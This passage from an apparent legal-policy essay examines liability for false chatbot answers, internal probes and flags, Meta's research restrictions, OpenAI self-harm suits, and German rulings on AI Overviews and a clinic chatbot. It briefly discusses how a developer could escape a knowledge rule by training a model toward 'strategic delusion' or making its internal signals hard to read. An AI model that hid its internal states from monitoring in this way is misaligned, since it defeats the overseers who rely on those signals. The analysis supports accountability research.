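If this is accurate, Meta acted much like the insurer in version 3. Sattizahn is a critic who wants Congress to act against the company, but others support parts of his account. SpaceDaily reports that six researchers accused Meta's lawyers of screening, editing and sometimes vetoing safety research to "establish plausible deniability". In a letter published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, senators refer to documents about a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and trafficking.

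Judge Yvonne Williams of D.C. Superior Court also read some of the messages in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the District's ongoing consumer protection suit. She examined four documents from November 2022 to July 2023. In two, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove results about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use the findings. Another concerned efforts to block or redesign a study of harm to teenagers' mental health. Williams held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so.

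Meta disagreed with the ruling and told reporters that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California reached a different result, refusing to lift the privilege from certain Meta documents about research on young users. But in July 2026 the District's highest court left Williams's order in place, finding no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

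Internal research hurt Meta at trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the research seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public, but the article quotes no jurors.

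The Los Angeles verdict was for negligence, so replacing a knowledge rule with a negligence rule would not have removed Meta's reason to avoid research. The insurance figures help explain why. Under negligence, a company that measures and acts on the results is better off than one that never measures, but a company that measures and does nothing may be worse off. Under liability without fault, a company that measures and does nothing is certainly worse off, because it pays for the probe as well as the damages. If managers expect to reject any fix the researchers recommend, they have little reason to fund the research under any of these rules.

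It is also hard to tell how much of Meta's reaction was due to liability. The restrictions followed a leak and a congressional inquiry, and a company can fear bad publicity as much as damages. A rule that kept internal research out of court would not protect companies from bad publicity.

### Companies that measured more

Other companies have responded to lawsuits by examining their products more closely. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reports that the March verdicts were prompting companies to focus on children's safety, with features such as age verification.

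OpenAI's experience is more relevant to probes, because plaintiffs have used its automatic flags against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence. The flags came from a system that classifies text and images, not from a probe of the model's activations, but a probe's flags would support the same legal argument, that the company had a warning and let the conversation continue.

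OpenAI faces a similar argument over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had closed the attacker's account and considered alerting the police, but did not alert them. She got around the ban by opening a second account. A claim filed in British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of her plans (Fortune, 2026). In April, families filed seven suits in San Francisco. One alleges that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to report an account flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

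OpenAI's promises suggest that lawsuits over flags don't always discourage measurement. AI CERTs, a training company, describes a letter to Canada's AI minister in which OpenAI proposed to refer more cases to the police and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. OpenAI also began reviewing Canadian cases it had flagged earlier. It denies wrongdoing and says that what it saw in 2025 did not meet its threshold for a referral. However, these are only promises, made while a government was watching, and a company accused of misstating policy limits would be under much less pressure.

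Developers also keep publishing findings that make their models look bad, such as Anthropic's on "fabrication awareness" and OpenAI's on how often its models guess wrong. They have reasons to do this that don't depend on liability. They need to find faults to fix them, their researchers want to publish, and some customers want evidence before they buy. New York and California will also require some of the largest developers to publish reports.

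Publishing such findings may also carry less legal risk than it seems, because a system card shows only general knowledge of errors. A log that attaches a score to each customer's answer is much riskier. A knowledge rule could therefore discourage developers from keeping the records that would help the insurance customer, even if they continued to publish system cards.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

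Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that the companies best able to foresee AI failures have the least incentive to do so. Negligence law usually limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. People can predict one another's mistakes fairly well because they have similar bodies, experiences and common sense, but models fail in ways that people wouldn't. Rane's examples include an image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and a version of Claude that stocked a vending machine with tungsten cubes.

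Ordinary users can't be expected to anticipate failures like these. Finding them requires testing the particular model, and if the model is closed, usually only its developer has enough access to test it thoroughly. Rane thinks developers currently gain little from such tests. A test that reveals a failure makes it harder for the developer to argue that the failure was unforeseeable, so the insurer's problem can arise even where nobody has to prove actual knowledge.

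Rane is right about internal signals, since outsiders can't measure them in a closed model. The argument is weaker for ordinary errors. For a few thousand dollars, an expert hired by the insurance customer can ask the chatbot 400 questions about empty houses and check the answers against the policy. A court can also hold a company to what it should have foreseen, and every developer now knows that models make things up. The system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain many tests of how their models can go wrong, although the companies choose what to include, so Rane goes too far in claiming that they publish none.

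Rane wants courts to presume that a model's behavior is unpredictable and to hold its creator responsible unless the creator can rebut the presumption, for example by publishing detailed tests or letting independent experts run them. An insurer or developer that had measured nothing would then be the most exposed to liability, so it could no longer save money by not testing. The effect would depend on how much testing a court demanded. A developer might do only enough to look diligent if expensive tests still left it open to most claims.

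### Publication, outside access and records

A developer can respond to legal risk by keeping its probes and publishing less. In a report, the Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published under EU law, and found a consistent gap between what the companies knew and what they claimed. Sattizahn describes a subtler method, saying Meta told him to present the harm he had found as an industry-wide problem, although his data were about Meta's own product. A developer could similarly report how often small open models register their own fabrications and say nothing about the model it sells.

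Letting outsiders test a model creates the same risk as internal research, because a tester who finds a fault will probably tell the company. A written report that the chatbot gets vacancy limits wrong would work much like Starbuck's letters. A knowledge rule therefore gives a company a reason to refuse access, limit what testers may examine, or have them report only to its lawyers. Under liability without fault, the company would benefit from free help finding errors, though it might still fear bad publicity.

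The rule also affects what developers share with their business customers. If liability depends only on knowledge, the developer and the insurer in version 2 may both prefer to keep the score separate from the policy, and the insurer might ask for a contract under which it never receives scores. An insurer that must pay for errors regardless of fault would want the scores and might pay extra for them.

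The rules differ most on record-keeping. If the insurer fears that a log will prove knowledge, it can delete the scores every night, along with the conversations and system prompts, which would make a replay impossible. Deleting records is only a limited defense, because employees can still testify from memory, as Boland did. The documents in the District's case were themselves messages between researchers about removing evidence.

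In a negligence case, keeping the log can save the insurer money. Suppose the insurer ran the probe but carelessly failed to check the flags. If it kept the log, it can show that the probe flagged only 24 of the 40 harmful answers, so checking the flags would not have helped the other 16 customers. If it deleted the log, all 40 customers can claim that the probe probably flagged their answer, and the insurer may owe another $80,000.

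## Rules the law could adopt

Courts and legislatures could deal with internal signals in at least six ways. They could treat a signal as ordinary evidence, count a strong one as the company's knowledge, ignore it until someone tells the company about the error, or require companies to monitor their models. They could also stop asking what the company knew, either by making it pay for false answers even when it was not at fault or by judging the answers against a standard of truthfulness.

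### Ordinary evidence

If lawmakers do nothing, American courts would probably treat a probe score as circumstantial evidence, like an engineer's email or a customer's complaint. A jury would decide what it shows about care or belief.

Konrad and colleagues' argument about approving AI systems supports it indirectly. They point out that hospitals don't need a theory of how surgeons think before letting them operate, because hospitals can rely on exams, supervised practice, results and the power to withdraw permission. On that view, a measurement from inside a model is useful but has no special authority.

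The main objection is that this leaves fraud and actual malice as they are, so a company that never measures still faces little risk of liability under either. The objection is strongest in defamation, because a public figure like Starbuck can't sue for negligence instead, as the insurance customer can.

### Counting a strong signal as knowledge

Imputation would make the insurer responsible for information represented inside its chatbot, even if no employee found out about it. Diamantis comes closest to supporting this rule by arguing that companies shouldn't escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms.

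A legislature would have to define a strong signal, and it couldn't do so with a score alone. Suppose a signal counts as knowledge when a flagged answer has at least a 90 percent chance of being false. A single flag from the insurer's probe meets that standard only if at least about 23 percent of the chatbot's answers are false. The same flag would therefore count as knowledge for a chatbot that is often wrong but not for a more accurate one.

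*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids saying false things. A rule based on internal signals enforces honesty, so a developer can satisfy it by changing what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a 30-day limit is 60 days. If it internally registers the correct limit, the insurer is exposed to a fraud claim. If it has been trained to register 60 days, the insurer is not, even though the customer gets the same wrong answer. The paper calls this "strategic delusion". It could happen without anyone planning it, if training rewards both the false answer and the appearance of honesty. A developer could also avoid liability under the rule by building a model whose internal signals are hard to read.

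Courts could punish a developer that deliberately corrupts its model's beliefs, and most developers wouldn't want a product that gets policies wrong. But neither point addresses beliefs that are corrupted by accident, and a plaintiff would find it hard to tell whether the corruption was deliberate.

### Waiting for notice

Under a notice rule, a signal inside the model affects liability only once a responsible person has seen it or someone has complained about the error. Volokh's notice-and-blocking theory is the best-developed version. The rule fits the ordinary meaning of knowledge and gives the company a chance to fix the problem before it has to pay damages.

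Google argued for a narrow version in Munich, saying it should be liable only after someone showed it an obvious violation. The case shows how hard it can be to give notice. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 about an AI Overview that linked their clients to scams. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. It later argued in court that neither the letter nor the form had made the violation obvious.

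A legislature could fix some of this by setting a deadline and requiring companies to accept complaints at a published address, but those rules wouldn't help the first victim. The insurance customer didn't know the answer was false until the insurer refused to pay, when it was too late for a complaint to help. Notice works much better for a libel that a chatbot keeps repeating than for an answer it gives once.

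### A duty to monitor, with some protection

A legislature could instead require companies to check their chatbots wherever reliable methods exist, and protect those that run the checks and act on the results. Rane similarly proposes that the law presume a developer is responsible unless it publishes detailed tests, and Henderson and colleagues also want the law to reward specific technical safeguards.

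The duty shouldn't name probes, because comparing answers with the policy may work better and cost less. Konrad and colleagues offer a better starting point, though they designed it for deciding whether to permit a use of AI, not for lawsuits. They ask whether:

- the permission covers a specific use;
- someone independent can check the outputs;
- the company monitors the system after release;
- a named person or body is accountable;
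- affected people can challenge a result;
- the company has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the system.

Failing any one of these is enough to withhold permission. The insurer in version 1 had an excellent probe but would fail because it assigned nobody to read the probe's flags. Voluntary monitoring seems to be rare even in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan or study for forward-looking monitoring after release.

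Protection could be a safe harbor, which limits liability or penalties, or a privilege, which keeps certain records out of court. Aviation has a safe harbor. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine them or suspend their license for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

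Medicine relies more on privilege. Nearly every American state protects the discussions of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes, and a 2005 federal law protects analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations. The patient's medical record remains available because it exists separately from the review. A similar privilege for the insurer would keep a committee's analysis of the flags out of court but still let the customer demand the conversation, the policy and the logged scores.

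Critics say such privileges hide the evidence victims most need. Florida's voters agreed in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of medical errors. An AI company could also abuse a privilege more easily than a pilot could, by routing its worst findings through a protected committee. The aviation model is less open to these objections than the medical one because it limits punishment without limiting compensation. A similar rule for chatbots could bar punitive damages against an insurer that measured what its chatbot internally knew, promptly corrected the problems it found and told the affected customers, while still making it pay for losses it carelessly caused.

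Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, already contains a limited safe harbor. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm, but gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through testing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and it doesn't cover a wrong answer about burst pipes. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish technical documentation from some suits over professionals' use of their products. That would encourage disclosure, but companies could disclose their error rates without reducing them.

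### Liability without fault

If the insurer must pay for every false answer that causes a loss, nobody has to prove what the chatbot knew. On the earlier figures, this would cost the insurer an average of $1 for each answer the chatbot gives. The insurer can add that to its premiums more easily than one family can absorb the whole loss.

American law already has rules of this type, but each has gaps. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or meant to mislead anyone. A company needs a reasonable basis for factual claims in its advertising before it makes them, so an insurer that promises "reliable answers about your cover" would have to measure how reliable those answers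 are. But consumers can't sue under the Act, and the Act applies to the business of insurance only where state law doesn't regulate it. State consumer laws often allow private suits, though some exempt insurers.

Warranty law makes a seller responsible for factual statements about goods when those statements form part of the deal, even if the seller honestly believed them. It would help someone who bought a pipe heater because a shop's chatbot wrongly said it worked at −20°C. It fits the insurance case less well, because an insurance policy isn't goods and the insurer's chatbot answered after the customer had bought the policy. Many states also refuse to let an insurer's mistaken statement create cover that the policy excludes, though they make exceptions.

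The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over defective ones. California's AB 316, a narrower 2025 law described in DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), stops companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law rules out Air Canada's argument but does not impose liability regardless of fault, since companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

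The First Amendment limits the use of a no-fault rule in defamation cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on a publisher that defames a private person, at least on a matter of public concern. Public figures must prove actual malice. A no-fault rule couldn't replace those requirements for Starbuck or Keene unless courts decide that chatbot output isn't protected speech or treat it differently for some other reason. That limit doesn't apply to the insurer's answer about its own policy, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial speech.

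Internal signals could still affect punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which also concerned an insurer's conduct, the Supreme Court held that a court reviewing punitive damages must consider how blameworthy the defendant was, including whether it acted maliciously or by mistake. The Court threw out an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. For a $40,000 loss, an award of nine times the compensation would be $360,000. An insurer that ignored a log it understood might face an award of that kind, but one that had no warning shouldn't. The log could then be worth more to the customer than the claim, so the insurer would again have a reason not to keep one.

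### The German rulings on Google and a beauty clinic

German courts have come closest to ignoring knowledge when deciding liability. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed its supposed tricks and gave readers advice on dealing with them. It cited a law firm's warning about a different company, which none of the linked pages connected with the publisher.

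German law distinguishes someone who directly causes an unlawful interference from someone who contributes to another person's. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that courts had treated ordinary search engines as contributors, liable only after notice of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court LG München I treated Google as a direct cause because its AI overview answered the question in its own words and made claims that appeared in no source, and because only Google could influence the algorithm. The publishers did not have to prove fault to stop the claims.

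Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that users' ability to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be of little use. They also rejected the comparison with search results, because the internet is usable without AI Overviews and Google could have compared the overview with its sources. They added that holding Google liable only for obvious violations would leave a gap in victims' protection, since victims couldn't sue the linked websites for something those sites never said. Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence.

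The judgment is narrow. The publishers won an injunction, not damages, for which German tort law generally requires intent or negligence. The judges also left open whether the duty to check a particular statement begins only after notice, because the publishers had already complained. An American court would be reluctant to issue such an order before trial because the First Amendment restricts banning speech in advance.

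A case from the appeal court in Hamm is closer to the insurance example. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025, in response to three neutral questions about the doctors' qualifications, the chatbot said they were specialists in plastic surgery, "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had a specialist qualification, and two of the titles don't exist. The company said it had given the chatbot only accurate material.

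The Hamm court held on 12 May 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. It didn't matter that no human had chosen the answers or that nobody could explain how the chatbot had produced them, because the company had put the chatbot into use and could control what it said. The company had shown this control by adding an instruction and a keyword filter after the complaint. As a fallback, the judges reasoned that the company hadn't taken enough care. Customers of a cosmetic clinic would obviously ask about qualifications, so the company should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. The judges left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

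By the same reasoning, a home insurer should expect questions about empty houses, and the customer's lawyer could argue this without a probe. But the Hamm case also ended in an injunction, and the court threatened fines only for culpable violations, so what the company knew could still matter if a court later considers fining it.

DLA Piper sees signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for chatbots on their own websites, though it says no similar American case appeared to have been decided by June 2026. Vetrugno finds the same trend in decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg. But a Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, so the court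 didn't treat them as Google's own use of the trademarks. The Munich and Berlin cases involved different claims, and a chatbot that invents a policy limit is closer to the Munich facts. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

### A standard of truthfulness

Evans and colleagues would judge what an AI system says, whatever it believes. Their target is the "negligent suspected-falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. An evaluator would ask two questions:

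1. How likely is the statement to be false, given how confidently the system made it?
2. Could a current AI system with the same information have seen the problem?

The evaluator can fail a statement without being certain that it is false. Even a statement that is probably true can fail if it sounds far more certain than the evidence allows. A system can avoid failing by expressing doubt or declining to answer.

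An expert could apply the test to the insurance chatbot without reading its activations, by giving ten current models the same policy and asking each the customer's question. If nine answer "30 days", the chatbot could feasibly have got it right, so its unqualified "Yes, you're covered" fails. If the insurer had loaded an old policy with a 60-day limit, the chatbot could not have detected the error, but Evans and colleagues would hold the company responsible for giving its own system misleading information. The standard would rise as models improved, and penalties would be heaviest for obvious falsehoods.

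"Truthful AI" proposes certifying systems before release and judging disputed statements afterwards. Its greatest concern is that political interests could capture whoever decides what is true. It suggests allowing disputed views that a system states with enough doubt, and continually reviewing past decisions. The risk of political capture is small for a question that a company's policy answers in one sentence, and much larger for claims about minimum wages or elections. A legislature could begin by covering only companies' statements about their own products.

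*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a duty that addresses a broader harm. The paper focuses less on blatant inventions than on "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with small errors, missing context or biased sources. Each answer may do little damage, but together they could degrade science, education and public knowledge. The paper finds only narrow duties to tell the truth in EU law. It proposes requiring developers of general-purpose models, and of products built on them, to bring outputs closer to reliable sources, represent a range of sources and decide how to do so through open, democratic processes.

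A court could not easily base a $40,000 award to one customer on that duty, and "plurality" gives little guidance on a 30-day limit. The duty seems better suited to a regulator that examines a whole product. Wachter and colleagues also write that language models have no internal conception of confidence, a claim that research on probes has since made doubtful. Even if they are wrong, their proposal is unaffected, because it depends on how a developer designs the model and not on what the model represents internally.

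### How the rules treat the insurance example

The table shows whether the insurer would probably have to pay, assuming the customer relied on the answer, the probe's reading was strong, and a cheap check would have caught the error.

| Rule | 1. Ignored score | 2. Developer's score | 3. Switched-off probe | 4. Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Yes for negligence; for fraud if a responsible employee understood the scores | For negligence, if the insurer should have checked | Probably for negligence; for fraud only with proof of guilty belief | For negligence, if the check was available then |
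| Imputation | Yes, as knowledge | Yes, as knowledge | Yes, if a replay finds the signal | Yes, as knowledge |
| Notice | If a responsible person saw the score | No, unless someone warned the insurer | Only if earlier flags or complaints gave notice | No, without an earlier complaint |
| Duty to monitor | Yes, with no safe harbor | If it neither got the scores nor made its own checks | Yes, unless it used another good check | If a reliable method existed then |
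| Liability without fault | Yes; perhaps punitive damages | Yes | Yes; perhaps punitive damages | Yes |
| Truthfulness standard | Yes, if current models could have got it right | Same | Same | Same |

The notice row covers only claims that depend on knowledge. A legislature could also keep negligence, which would give the customer the same negligence claim as in the first row. The truthfulness row holds only if a legislature lets victims collect damages, which Evans and colleagues' standard doesn't require.

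### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. If 1 percent of all answers are false, and a better probe caught 60 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of true ones, a flagged answer would have an 86 percent chance of being false, instead of 23 percent. A logged warning would then be far harder to dismiss, and a duty to monitor would be easier to justify. Researchers could also test whether safe harbors work by comparing how often companies test their chatbots, and how many errors they correct, before and after a legislature adopts one. Google's claim that liability would make AI in search impossible is a prediction about costs, which Google could have supported with figures.

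Better probes wouldn't settle whether a company can be guilty of fraud when no person there doubted the answer. Someone who thinks fraud is a judgment about people will refuse to attribute the model's knowledge to the company, even if the probe never makes a mistake. The probe may not matter to those who mainly want victims compensated, because the customer's house is flooded whatever the probe shows.

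The same disagreement arises even if the insurer does everything a careful company should. In the earlier calculation, its probe still misses 16 harmful errors, which cost customers $80,000. Those 16 customers bear the loss under negligence and the insurer bears it under liability without fault, and measuring the model cannot show which of them ought to pay.
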